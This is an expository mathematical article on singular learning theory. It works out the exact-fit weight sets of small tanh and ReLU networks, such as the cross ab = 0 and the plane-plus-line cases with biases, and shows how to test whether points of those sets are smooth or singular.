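# The weights that fit a target exactly in a small two-layer network, and why they form a singular set

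## Setting up the network, the target and the loss

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output comes close to some target function. Neural networks rarely have a single best setting of the weights, as a textbook statistical model does. Different weights, forming lines, curves or surfaces, can compute exactly the same function, and if that function is the target, all of them fit it perfectly.

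Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies the shape of such sets. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes the set for neural networks as a real analytic variety with singularities. Roughly, this means that it is the solution set of well-behaved equations, and that at some points, such as where two lines cross, it is not a smooth line or sheet. The shape matters in practice because several standard approximations in statistics assume the loss is bowl-shaped around the best weights, and they fail where it isn't. Nobody can draw the set for a network with billions of weights, but a little algebra and calculus are enough to find every point of it when the network has only two or four.

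### The network and its inputs

The network takes one number x and returns one number:

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x) + … + a_Hσ(b_Hx)

Each term is a unit, also called a hidden neuron. The unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight b, applies a fixed function σ called the activation, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight a. A network of H units has 2H weights, and one choice of all of them is a point w in a 2H-dimensional weight space. With one unit, that space is a plane, which can be drawn on paper, but with two units it has four dimensions.

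The calculation uses two activations. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that passes through the origin with slope 1 and levels off towards 1 on the right and −1 on the left. It is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), is zero for negative z and equals z for positive z, with a kink at the origin. In a tanh unit, a tanh(bx), a large b makes the curve nearly a step, while a small b makes it close to the straight line abx. The coefficient a scales the curve vertically and turns it upside down when negative.

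Most networks used in practice also add a constant, called a bias, inside each hidden unit and another at the output. The network here omits them so that the weight space has fewer dimensions. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) also omitted them in the first simulation of *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, which had one input and two hidden units but used a different S-shaped activation, the logistic function.

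Authors use different names for such a network because they count different things. Murfet and colleagues count the two rows of weights and call it a two-layer network. Fukumizu and Amari also count the input and call it a three-layer perceptron. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, still uses "three-layer" for networks with one row of ReLU units. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, call a network with a single hidden unit a one-layer network. All of these networks have one hidden layer and a linear output.

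The inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], so the average of any quantity g(x) is ½∫₋₁¹ g(x) dx. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1/3. The target t(x) is either the zero function or the output of a single unit with both weights equal to 1, which is tanh(x) for a tanh network and ReLU(x) for a ReLU network. The zero target shows in isolation how a unit's weights can vary without changing the output.

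### The loss, and the weights that bring it to zero

The loss K is half the mean squared difference between network and target:

K(w) = ½ · average of (f(x) − t(x))² = ¼∫₋₁¹ (f(x) − t(x))² dx

The formula for K comes from a probability model. Suppose that each observed output y is t plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model assumes the same noise around f. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of y and the model's. With normal noise, that logarithm is ½(y − f)² − ½(y − t)². Substituting y = t + noise gives ½(t − f)² + noise × (t − f). The second term averages to zero, and the first to K. The average is over the whole input distribution and all possible noise, so K is the loss with unlimited data.

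When the target is zero, a single tanh unit with a = b = 1 has K = ½(1 − tanh 1) ≈ 0.119.

K is never negative. The weights at which it equals zero make up the true-parameter set W0, and a target is realisable if W0 contains at least one point. Both targets above are realisable. Any network computes the zero function when all its outgoing weights are 0, and it computes the one-unit target when one unit has weights 1 and 1 and the others have a = 0. Many other functions are not realisable. For example, a sum of tanh units without biases is odd, while |x| is even, so for the target |x| the cross term in the square averages to zero and K = ½ · (average of f²) + 1/6, which is at least 1/6 however many units the network has. Murfet and colleagues stress that the standard theorems of singular learning theory depend on realisability and need changes without it.

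Although K is an average over inputs, K = 0 forces f and t to agree at every input in [−1, 1]. Suppose they differed by d > 0 at one input. Both functions are continuous, so they would differ by at least d/2 on some interval of length δ containing that input, and K would be at least ¼ · δ · (d/2)² = δd²/16, which is above zero. The argument needs continuity, because two functions that differ only at x = 0.3 also have K = 0. Finding W0 therefore means solving f(x) = t(x) for all x in [−1, 1] at once.

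### The straight line, and regular and singular models

A straight-line fit shows what statisticians normally expect of K. Let the model be f(x) = u + vx, with intercept u and slope v, and let the target be the line u₀ + v₀x. With the same inputs,

K = ½(u − u₀)² + ⅙(v − v₀)²

K is zero only at u = u₀, v = v₀, so W0 is a single point. K rises from that point in every direction, forming a bowl with oval contours.

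Two properties of the model produce the bowl. The line is identifiable, which means that different weights always give different functions, so W0 can never hold more than one point. The other property concerns small changes of the weights, and the tool for it is the Fisher information matrix. For a model with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its entry in row i and column j is

I(w)ᵢⱼ = average of (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ)

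Here ∂f/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the output at x changes as the weight wᵢ changes. Statistics textbooks define the matrix through derivatives of a log-probability. With normal noise of variance 1, the two definitions agree because the derivative of the log-probability is (y − f) · ∂f/∂wᵢ and the squared noise averages to 1.

A small step along a direction r in weight space changes the output at x in proportion to r₁∂f/∂w₁ + r₂∂f/∂w₂ + …, and rᵀI(w)r is the average square of that sum. The matrix I(w) is positive definite if this average is above zero in every direction, which means that every direction changes the function to first order. Otherwise, some direction leaves the output the same, to first order, at every input. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions that change the function to first order.

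The derivatives of the straight line are 1 and x, so its Fisher information matrix has 1 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whatever u and v are. These numbers are also the curvatures of the bowl. A formula in Murfet and colleagues' appendix shows that this match holds at any exact fit. Differentiating K twice gives the Fisher information matrix plus a term containing the factor f − t, which is zero everywhere on W0. So at an exact fit, K is a true bowl if the Fisher matrix is positive definite, and K has no curvature in any direction that the matrix sends to zero.

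A model is regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every weight setting, and singular otherwise, as defined in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Murfet and colleagues call these singular models "strictly singular", which helps avoid confusion because the web page *singular learning theory* treats regular models as special cases of singular ones. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also applies the terms to individual weight settings. A model is regular at w if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite there, and singular at w otherwise.

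A singular model can have a smooth set W0. For example, the model f(x) = (u + v)x splits the slope of a line through the origin into two weights. When it is fitted to cx, K = ⅙(u + v − c)², and W0 is the line u + v = c. Both derivatives equal x, so the matrix has rank 1 everywhere and the model is singular, yet W0 is smooth. "Singular" in the name of a model describes how its weights relate to its functions, while a singular point is a point near which the set W0 is not a smooth manifold. A singular model need not have any singular points. Chatterjee and Sudijono exclude this kind of redundancy from linear regression by requiring that the averaged products of the input features form an invertible matrix. Two copies of the feature x fail that requirement, and deleting one copy fixes the model.

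Deleting parameters does not remove the redundancy in a single tanh unit, a tanh(bx). Its derivatives are tanh(bx) with respect to a, and ax/cosh²(bx) with respect to b. The first is zero at every input when b = 0, and the second is zero at every input when a = 0. The Fisher information matrix therefore loses rank exactly where ab = 0, which is where the unit's output is the zero function. Everywhere else the matrix is positive definite, because the two derivatives are not multiples of each other. In the pointwise sense, the model is therefore regular at almost every weight setting and singular only on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. It is not identifiable away from those lines either, but only because (a, b) and (−a, −b) compute the same function. By contrast, Murfet and colleagues prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every weight setting where some hidden weight or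 bias is nonzero.

Chatterjee and Sudijono trace the problem to the outer weights by comparing two models. The logistic model s(α + βx), where s rises from 0 to 1, has two weights, and its Fisher information matrix is invertible as long as the input varies. Adding an outgoing weight δ and a constant γ gives the one-unit network γ + δs(α + βx), in which different weights can give the same function and the matrix can lose rank. For example, the network equals the constant function ½ when α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1, but also when γ = ½ and δ = 0 for any α and β, because an outgoing weight of zero makes the incoming ones irrelevant. At β = 0, the derivatives with respect to γ and δ are both constant in x, so the matrix loses rank.

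Their larger point is that this defect has a benefit. They prove that whenever the input and output have a learnable relationship, the best-fitting network captures some of it. By contrast, for a smooth model that meets their identifiability conditions, the best fit to some non-constant target is a constant. They do not address whether gradient descent finds the best fit.

### Why analytic functions matter

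A function is real analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point. Tanh is real analytic (near zero it equals x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − …), but ReLU is not, because it has no derivative at zero.

For a tanh network, K is a real analytic function of the weights, because sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so is their average over the inputs in [−1, 1]. Its set of zeros, W0, is therefore a real analytic set. On a connected region, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere cannot be zero on any open part of the region. Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, gives a short proof of the stronger result that the zeros have zero volume. Near a zero with a nonzero gradient, the implicit function theorem shows that the nearby zeros lie on a surface of one dimension less. If the gradient is also zero, some higher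 derivative must be nonzero, since otherwise the power series would be zero. The same argument then applies to a derivative one order below the first nonzero one.

For the tanh network with the zero target, K is analytic in (a, b) and is about 0.119 at a = b = 1. Since K is not zero everywhere, W0 cannot contain a disc of the plane, however small, so every exact fit has imperfect fits arbitrarily close to it. The network is also analytic in x, so two tanh networks that agree on [−1, 1] agree for all x.

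Two ReLU networks with biases can agree on [−1, 1] and differ elsewhere. For example, the unit a · ReLU(bx − c) outputs zero on all of [−1, 1] whenever c is larger than |b|, and the weights that satisfy this condition fill an open region. Without biases this cannot happen, because a ReLU network is then linear on each side of zero, so two networks that agree on [−1, 1] agree everywhere.

The loss of a ReLU network is not always analytic. Murfet and colleagues give a minimal example that compares ReLU(x − c) with ReLU(x), where c is a shift. For inputs uniform on [−1, 1], and up to a constant factor, the loss K is c² − ⅔c³ when c lies between 0 and 1, and c² − ⅓c³ when c lies between −1 and 0. The two formulas have the same value, slope and second derivative at c = 0, but their third derivatives are −4 and −2, so no single power series covers both sides. For ReLU units, the algebra has to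 be split into cases according to the signs of the incoming weights.

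## Solving for the weights that make one tanh unit output zero

A single tanh unit has two weights, and it fits the zero target when a tanh(bx) = 0 for every x between −1 and 1. The input x = 1 is enough to find the solutions. At that input the condition is a tanh(b) = 0, so either a = 0 or tanh(b) = 0, and tanh is zero only at zero. Every exact fit therefore has a = 0 or b = 0. Conversely, if a = 0 the output is 0 · tanh(bx) = 0 at every input, and if b = 0 the output is a · tanh(0) = 0 at every input. So

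W0 = {a = 0} ∪ {b = 0}

where ∪ means "together with". On a sheet of paper with a along the horizontal axis and b along the vertical one, W0 is the two axes themselves, extended without end.

On the line a = 0, the zero-output branch, the incoming weight b can take any value because the outgoing weight a multiplies the hidden value tanh(bx) by zero. This holds even when tanh(bx) is nearly a step function of the input. On the line b = 0, the zero-input branch, a can take any value because the hidden value is tanh(0) = 0 for every input.

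The lines cross at the origin, where both weights are zero. At a = 0, b = 3, even a small change in a makes the output nonzero, and at a = 3, b = 0, a small change in b does the same. At the origin, changing only one weight leaves the output at zero, however large the change. If both weights move to 0.5, the unit computes 0.5 tanh(0.5x), which reaches 0.23 at x = 1. W0 is not a smooth curve near the origin, because four arms leave that point and a smooth curve would have only two.

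### The loss around the lines

For the zero target, the loss is half the average of a² tanh²(bx). Two standard facts give the average: tanh²(z) = 1 − 1/cosh²(z), and 1/cosh²(z) is the derivative of tanh(z). Hence

½∫₋₁¹ tanh²(bx) dx = 1 − ½ · [tanh(bx)/b]₋₁¹ = 1 − tanh(b)/b

and so

K(a, b) = ½a²(1 − tanh(b)/b)

At b = 0 the fraction is 0/0, but it tends to 1 as b approaches 0, so K = 0 there, as expected.

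Doubling a always multiplies the loss K by four, but increasing b only raises K toward a limit of ½a². For large b, the hidden value is close to +1 or −1 at almost every input, so its square averages nearly 1.

The power series tanh(b) = b − b³/3 + 2b⁵/15 − … turns the formula into

K = a²b²/6 − a²b⁴/15 + …

At a = b = 0.5, the exact loss is ½ · 0.25 · (1 − 0.9242) ≈ 0.0095, while the leading term a²b²/6 is about 0.0104, or 10% too high. The second term of the series removes most of the error and brings the estimate to 0.0094. Since a enters both K and the leading term only through the factor a², the quality of the approximation depends on b alone:

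| b | K / a² | Leading term / a² | Exact loss as a share of the leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00166 | 0.00167 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.0379 | 0.0417 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.667 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.400 | 4.17 | 10% |

The share falls steadily as b moves away from zero. To prove it, write

K / (a²b²) = ½ · average of (tanh(bx)/b)² = ½ · average of x² · (tanh(bx)/(bx))²

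The ratio tanh(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the tanh curve at z. The curve flattens away from zero, so this slope falls from 1 towards 0 as |z| grows. A larger |b| therefore lowers the average.

It follows that for |b| up to some bound B, K lies between two constant multiples of a²b². The upper constant is always 1/6, and the lower one is the value of K/(a²b²) at b = B. For B = 1 this gives

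0.119 a²b² ≤ K ≤ 0.167 a²b²

For B = 5 the lower constant is 0.016. No positive lower constant works for all b, because K never exceeds ½a² while a²b² grows without limit as |b| increases.

Such bounds let us replace the loss K with the polynomial a²b² when estimating how much weight space lies close to W0. The two have the same zeros and, for bounded b, shrink at the same rate near those zeros, and the estimate depends only on these properties. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (NIPS 1999) states the general fact that near any exact fit, an analytic loss lies between two positive multiples of some polynomial.

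The formula also gives the shape of the loss across each line. For fixed b ≠ 0, K is exactly a parabola in a, with second derivative 1 − tanh(b)/b. For fixed a ≠ 0, K is close to a parabola in b when b is small, with second derivative a²/3. The valley around the line b = 0 gets steeper without limit as a grows, while the second derivative across the line a = 0 stays below 1. Both valleys flatten towards the origin, where every second derivative of K is zero.

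Murfet and colleagues call a model minimally singular if, near every exact fit, suitable local coordinates turn the loss K into a sum of squares with positive coefficients. The tanh unit has this form, with one square, at every point of the two lines except the origin. The form is impossible at the origin because all second derivatives of K are zero there. A sum of one or more squares has at least one nonzero second derivative at that point, and a smooth change of coordinates cannot remove it. A sum with no squares would make K zero in a whole neighbourhood of the origin, which it is not.

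### Several inputs

Let the unit take N inputs x₁, …, x_N, each uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of the others. It computes a tanh(b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N) and has N + 1 weights. Setting x₁ = 1 and the other inputs to 0 gives a tanh(b₁) = 0. Doing the same for each input in turn shows that if a is not zero, every incoming weight must be. So

W0 = {a = 0} ∪ {b₁ = … = b_N = 0}

The set a = 0 is now a hyperplane with N free weights, while the other branch, b = 0, is still a line along which only the weight a varies. They meet at the origin. With two inputs, the weight space has three dimensions, and W0 is a plane with a line through it. For example, the weights a = 0, b₁ = 2, b₂ = −1 lie on the plane and give 0 · tanh(2x₁ − x₂) = 0, and the weights a = 5, b₁ = b₂ = 0 lie on the line and give 5 tanh(0) = 0. The weights a = 5, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 lie on neither branch and give 5 tanh(x₂), which is not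 the zero function.

The bounds carry over to N inputs. Let |b|² = b₁² + … + b_N². The average of (b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N)² is |b|²/3 because the cross terms average to zero, and tanh²(z) is at most z², so K ≤ a²|b|²/6. If |b₁| + … + |b_N| ≤ B, then the sum inside the tanh stays in [−B, B], where tanh(z)/z is at least tanh(B)/B, so K ≥ (tanh(B)/B)² · a²|b|²/6.

Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, study this kind of unit with a general function in place of the tanh. Their unit is a·f(b, x), where b has N components and f(0, x) = 0 for every x. In their main example f is linear in b, so the unit computes ab₁e₁(x) + … + ab_N e_N(x), where e₁, …, e_N are fixed functions. The product of any two different functions averages to 0, and the square of each averages to 1. For the zero target they find the same hyperplane, a = 0, and line, b = 0.

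They also remark that the substitution w_j = ab_j turns this example into an ordinary regular model with N weights. In that model only w = 0 fits the zero target exactly, so W0 becomes a single point. The crossing in W0 therefore comes entirely from writing each w_j as a product. The substitution doesn't work for a tanh unit, because b affects the shape of the curve as well as its slope, so the product ab determines the function only when it is zero. For example, ab is 0.25 both for a = b = 0.5 and for a = 0.25, b = 1, but the cubic terms of the outputs are −0.021x³ and −0.083x³.

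Watanabe and Amari call every point on both branches a singularity because the Fisher information matrix is degenerate there, although W0 as a geometric set is singular only at the origin. Away from the origin, the matrix has rank 1 on the hyperplane, where only a change in a alters the function to first order, and rank N on the line, where a change in any of the N incoming weights does. At the origin the rank is 0.

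### Biases inside and outside the unit

With a hidden bias c, the unit computes a tanh(bx + c). If a is not zero, bx + c must be zero at every input. At x = 0 this forces c = 0, and then x = 1 forces b = 0. So

W0 = {a = 0} ∪ {b = c = 0}

which is a plane and a line in three-dimensional weight space, just as for two inputs. A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Setting b = 0 alone no longer silences the unit. The weights a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 give the constant output 3 tanh(1) ≈ 2.28. For small weights, the loss is close to ½a²(b²/3 + c²). The bias counts for three times as much as the incoming weight in that sum because the constant input 1 has average square 1, whereas x² averages 1/3.

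The constant output also matters for the Fisher information matrix. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, states that the matrix of a network with one hidden layer is degenerate if and only if fewer hidden units could compute the same function. This is true of the unit without biases, whose matrix loses rank only where the output is zero and no unit is needed. With a hidden bias, the rule holds only if the smaller networks include the constant functions. At a = 3, b = 0, c = 1, the output is 2.28, but the matrix loses rank for the same reason as in Chatterjee and Sudijono's one-unit network at β = 0.

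Adding an output bias d gives a tanh(bx + c) + d, with four weights. Suppose first that a = 0. The output is then d, so d = 0, and b and c are free. Now suppose that a is not zero. Then tanh(bx + c) has to equal the constant −d/a at every input, and since tanh is strictly increasing, bx + c cannot vary with x, so b = 0. What remains is a tanh(c) + d = 0. Therefore

W0 = {a = d = 0} ∪ {b = 0, d = −a tanh(c)}

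Both branches are two-dimensional sheets. The sheet a = d = 0 is flat, with coordinates b and c. The other has b = 0 and coordinates a and c, and it is curved because the output bias d must cancel the constant a tanh(c). For instance, a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 now gives an exact fit if d = −3 tanh(1) ≈ −2.28.

A point on both sheets has a = b = d = 0, and the equation d = −a tanh(c) then holds for every c. The sheets therefore cross along a line on which only c varies. This requires both biases. With an output bias but no hidden bias, the input x = 0 forces d = 0, and W0 is again two lines that meet at one point.

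The loss gives a clear picture of the crossing. Let m and V be the mean and variance of tanh(bx + c) over the inputs. Splitting the average square of the output into its squared mean and its variance gives

K = ½(d + am)² + ½a²V

The variance V is zero exactly when b = 0, and for small b it is close to b²/(3 cosh⁴(c)). So if c is fixed and d is set to −am, the remaining loss is about a²b²/(6 cosh⁴(c)), which is zero on the same cross in a and b as before. The coefficient is 1/6 at c = 0 and about 0.029 at c = 1, so the loss around the cross becomes flatter as the hidden bias moves away from zero, but the cross is there at every value of c.

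### Where the example comes from

Watanabe's 1999 NIPS paper contains a two-unit version of the example, a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) with the zero target. Watanabe gives W0 as the common zeros of two polynomials:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0

Setting a₂ = 0 reduces the pair to a₁b₁ = 0, the cross of the single unit.

The equations come from the power series of the output, P₁x − P₃x³/3 + 2P₅x⁵/15 − …, where P_k = a₁b₁ᵏ + a₂b₂ᵏ. An output of zero requires P₁, P₃, P₅ and all the later coefficients to vanish, which looks like infinitely many conditions. But multiplying out shows that

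P₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)P₃ − b₁²b₂²P₁

and the same relation gives P₇ from P₅ and P₃, and so on up the series. Once P₁ and P₃ are zero, every later coefficient is zero as well. A single unit needs just one equation because ab³ is b² times ab.

Subtracting b₂²P₁ from P₃ leaves a₁b₁(b₁² − b₂²), which must also be zero. If a₁b₁ = 0, then a₂b₂ = 0 too, and each unit outputs zero by itself. Otherwise b₂ = ±b₁ and the units cancel each other, which cannot happen in a one-unit network. This requires a₂ = −a₁ if b₂ = b₁, and a₂ = a₁ if b₂ = −b₁.

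Near the origin, Watanabe replaces the loss of this network with the polynomial P₁² + P₃², citing his 1998 article *On the Generalization Error by a Layered Statistical Model with Bayesian Estimation*. The example is therefore probably older than his 1999 paper. That paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, describes the true-parameter set of a neural network in general terms, as an analytic variety with singular points. A longer journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed in 2001. Watanabe and Amari (2002) treat a single unit and write out the hyperplane and the line.

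Washino and Takahashi, of Konan University, have since used the power-series method to find the polynomial equations of W0 for two hidden units when the target needs zero or one unit, and then considered networks of any width. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a forum post criticizing singular learning theory, uses a two-layer network that learns the zero function to argue that realistic models are far more degenerate than their exact singularities would predict.

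## Testing whether a point of the solution set is smooth or singular

In the two-weight plane, the set ab = 0 consists of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and a drawing shows that they cross at the origin. A network with two tanh units has four weights, so its true-parameter set W0 cannot be drawn directly, and we need tests that work from the equations. We can check each test on ab = 0, where the drawing shows which point is singular.

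### Smooth manifolds and smooth points

A smooth manifold of dimension k is a set that, near each of its points, looks like a smoothly bent piece of flat k-dimensional space. Smooth curves have k = 1, smooth surfaces have k = 2, and an isolated point counts as a manifold with k = 0.

A point p of a set S in d-dimensional space is smooth if some open region around p has new coordinates y₁, …, y_d in which S consists of exactly the points where all coordinates after the first k are zero, for some k. The new coordinates must have derivatives of every order with respect to the old ones, and the old with respect to the new. S is then a smooth manifold near p. If no such coordinates exist, p is a singular point.

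A curve in the plane is smooth at a point p exactly when, near p, it is the graph of a smooth function, either b = h(a) or a = h(b). The circle a² + b² = 1 is the graph of b = √(1 − a²) near (0, 1) and of a = √(1 − b²) near (1, 0), so it is smooth at both points, although no single graph of this kind covers the whole circle.

The original coordinates show that the cross is smooth at the point a = 0, b = 3, because inside a disc of radius 1 around that point, W0 is just the set a = 0. The same is true at a = 0, b = 0.01 with a disc of radius 0.005. Every disc around the origin contains parts of both lines, so the original coordinates fail there. This doesn't prove that the origin is singular, because other coordinates might work. A proof requires a property that all smooth manifolds have and the cross lacks.

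### Three tests on the cross

The simplest such property is the number of connected pieces left after removing a point. Removing the origin from W0 leaves four half-lines, while removing a point from a short stretch of smooth curve leaves two pieces. (The stretch has to be short because a whole circle without one point is still in one piece.) A change of coordinates is continuous in both directions, so it maps connected pieces to connected pieces and preserves their number. W0 is therefore not a curve near the origin. It is not an isolated point either, since there are other exact fits arbitrarily close to the origin, and it is not a patch of the plane, since it contains no disc. These are the only possibilities for a smooth set in the plane, so the origin is a singular point of W0.

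Counting pieces works less well in higher dimensions. The tanh unit with a hidden bias c and an output bias d has two sheets of exact fits, which cross along a line. Removing one point of that line leaves the sheets joined along the rest of it, so a single piece remains, as it does when we remove a point from an ordinary surface.

A second test uses the gradient, the list of first derivatives of an equation's left-hand side. The implicit function theorem states that if a smooth function g is zero at p and its gradient there is not zero, then the zeros of g near p form a smooth manifold with one dimension fewer than the space. For g = ab, the gradient is (b, a). At a = 0, b = 3 it is (3, 0), so the theorem applies. It applies at every point on the two lines except the origin, where the gradient is (0, 0).

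The theorem does not settle whether a point is smooth if the gradient there is zero. The function g = a², for example, has zero gradient all along the line a = 0, yet the line is smooth. Replacing a² = 0 with a = 0 fixes this, because the new equation has the same solutions and a nonzero gradient. No such replacement exists for the cross. Any smooth function g that is zero on both lines is constant along each axis, so ∂g/∂a and ∂g/∂b are both zero at the origin. If W0 were a smooth curve near the origin, the coordinate y₂ in the definition would be zero on W0 and have a nonzero gradient, a contradiction.

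Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, use this idea to define singular points. They take polynomials that generate all the polynomials vanishing on the set, and write their gradients as the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian. The Jacobian has the same rank almost everywhere on the set, and the singular points are those where the rank drops. Every polynomial that vanishes on the cross is a multiple of ab, so the Jacobian there has the single row (b, a). Its rank is 1 everywhere on the cross except at the origin, where it is 0.

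Their definition assumes a set that is not a union of smaller ones, and this matters when the branches differ in dimension. With a hidden bias but no output bias, W0 is the plane a = 0 together with the line b = c = 0, and the generators are ab and ac. Their gradients with respect to (a, b, c) are (b, a, 0) and (c, 0, a). Away from the origin, these gradients have rank 1 on the plane and 2 on the line, which is correct because a plane in three dimensions needs one equation and a line needs two. The test must therefore compare the rank with the number of equations needed for the branch containing the point. At the origin the rank is 0, which is too low for either branch, so the origin is singular.

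The last of the three tests uses tangent directions, which are the limits of unit vectors from p to other points of the set as those points approach p. At a smooth point, the nonnegative multiples of these directions fill a flat space through p of the same dimension as the manifold. At a = 3, b = 0 they fill the a-axis. At the origin they fill both axes. A flat space that contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also contain their sum (1, 1), but no exact fits approach the origin along the diagonal, so the origin is singular.

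This test also shows that the points where the two sheets cross are singular. At each of these points, the tangent directions fill two planes that share one line, the direction in which only c varies. The sum of a direction from one plane and a direction from the other usually lies in neither plane.

At the origin, the gradient test allows the diagonal direction but the tangent test rules it out. Changing both weights by s gives ab = s², which is zero to first order but not to second. The gradient of ab is zero at the origin, so every direction is allowed to first order. These directions fill the whole plane, which has more dimensions than the curve. Shahverdi and colleagues describe a singular point as one whose tangent space has too many dimensions.

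### The wrong equation: testing the loss

Applying the gradient test to K itself gives the wrong answer, even though W0 is by definition the set where K = 0. K is smooth and never negative, so each of its zeros is a minimum, where its gradient must be zero. The test would therefore classify every point on both lines as singular.

The trouble comes from squaring, which keeps an equation's solutions but makes the gradient zero at all of them. Near the origin K behaves like a²b²/6, and the gradient of (ab)² is 2ab · (b, a). The factor ab is zero on all of W0, so this gradient is zero there even where (b, a), the gradient of ab, is not.

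The network's output works better for this test than its loss, because the output takes both signs. At the input x = 1, the output is a tanh(b), which is zero exactly on W0. Its gradient is (tanh(b), a/cosh²(b)), which equals (0.995, 0) at a = 0, b = 3 and (0, 3) at a = 3, b = 0. The gradient vanishes only at the origin, which agrees with the picture.

Sums of squares cause the same problem in other fields. *On local real algebraic geometry and applications to kinematics* (2019) discusses equations in three variables whose real solutions form the z-axis, a smooth line, although their complex solutions do not form a manifold near any point of that line. The equation x² + y² = 0 has this property. Its gradient (2x, 2y, 0) is zero along the entire z-axis, and its complex solutions form two planes that cross there. Replacing the given equations with generators of all the polynomials that vanish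 on the real solutions fixes the problem. In this example, the generators are x and y. Software can compute such generators, but the computation is harder than the corresponding one over the complex numbers.

Even the full list of polynomials can make a smooth point of a real solution set look singular. For example, the polynomial y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ has zero gradient at the origin, but its real solutions form a smooth curve. For each x, y³ + 2x²y increases with y, so exactly one y solves the equation. Writing y = x²u turns the equation into x²u³ + 2u = 1, and the implicit function theorem then gives u as a smooth function of x, with u = ½ at x = 0. The algebraic definition still counts the origin as singular, because other complex solutions pass through it. Allowing all smooth functions, as in the argument for the cross, correctly identifies the origin as smooth, since y − x²u(x) has a nonzero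 gradient there. For the cross, the two definitions agree.

In singular learning theory, a singularity of K often means any zero of K where the gradient is also zero, which makes every exact fit a singularity, including the bottom of an ordinary bowl. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory forum post, uses the word this way and calls the exact fits of a singular model "degenerate singularities" because the matrix of second derivatives of K is also degenerate there. These terms describe the function K, so a point they apply to may still be a smooth point of W0.

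### A smooth curve and a cusp

The model f(x) = abx is a unit with no activation function. Fitted to the target x, its loss is K = ⅙(ab − 1)², which is zero only when ab = 1, so the solution set W0 is a hyperbola. One branch has both weights positive and the other has both negative. Each branch is the graph of the smooth function b = 1/a, so every point of W0 is smooth. The branch with b > 0 is also the solution set for one ReLU unit.

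All three tests agree with this. Removing a point from a short stretch of the hyperbola leaves two pieces. The gradient of ab − 1 is (b, a), the same as for the cross, but it vanishes only at the origin, which is not on the hyperbola. The tangent directions at (1, 1) form the single line spanned by (1, −1). The gradient of K, however, is ⅓(ab − 1) · (b, a), which is zero all along the hyperbola. It also vanishes on the cross, so a vanishing gradient of K does not distinguish the smooth hyperbola from the cross.

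Changing the target to cx changes the hyperbola to ab = c. For positive c, its nearest points to the origin are (√c, √c) and (−√c, −√c), at a distance of √(2c). With c = 0.01 that distance is 0.14, and at a = 1 the curve is 0.01 from the a-axis. From further away its two branches look like a cross, but the curve is smooth for every c except exactly 0. A coarse plot of low-loss weights can therefore easily make a smooth solution set look singular.

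The cusp shows that the piece count alone cannot prove a point is smooth. In a plane with coordinates x and y (x is not the network's input here), the cusp is the curve y² = x³, which consists of the points (t², t³) for all real t. Two arms leave the origin to the right, one above the x-axis and one below. Each point comes from only one t, the cube root of y, so the curve is a continuously bent line. Removing the origin therefore leaves two pieces, and the curve passes the piece count.

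The curve y² = x³ is singular at the origin. Near a smooth point, a curve is the graph of a smooth function of x or of y. This curve is not a graph over x, because it has two values of y for every positive x and none for negative x. It is a graph over y, given by x = |y|^(2/3), but this function has no derivative at 0, because the ratio x/|y| = |y|^(−1/3) grows without limit as y approaches 0. The tangent test also detects the cusp if it distinguishes opposite directions. Both branches leave the origin in the direction (1, 0) and neither leaves in the direction (−1, 0), whereas a smooth curve would leave in two opposite directions.

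Shahverdi and colleagues pair the cusp with the nodal cubic y² = x²(x + 1), a curve that makes a loop and crosses itself at the origin with slopes 1 and −1. Near the origin, the new coordinates u = y − x√(x + 1) and v = y + x√(x + 1) turn its equation into uv = 0, the equation of the cross. Pieces must be counted close to the point, because removing the origin from the whole curve leaves three pieces, the loop and the two outer arms, while removing it from the part inside a small disc leaves four.

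### Why W0 is an analytic variety

The cross is a manifold except at one point. For any tanh network the loss is analytic, so its zero set W0 is a real analytic set, also called an analytic variety. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024) point out in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* that, near any point, the zeros of an analytic function that is not zero everywhere form a finite union of manifolds of lower dimension than the space.

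For the cross, the pieces are the origin, which is a manifold of dimension 0, and the four open half-lines a > 0, a < 0, b > 0 and b < 0. The two full lines also cover the cross, but they overlap at the origin. With two biases, the pieces are the line where the sheets cross and four half-sheets. An analytic variety can have singular points but need not, and the hyperbola ab = 1 has none.

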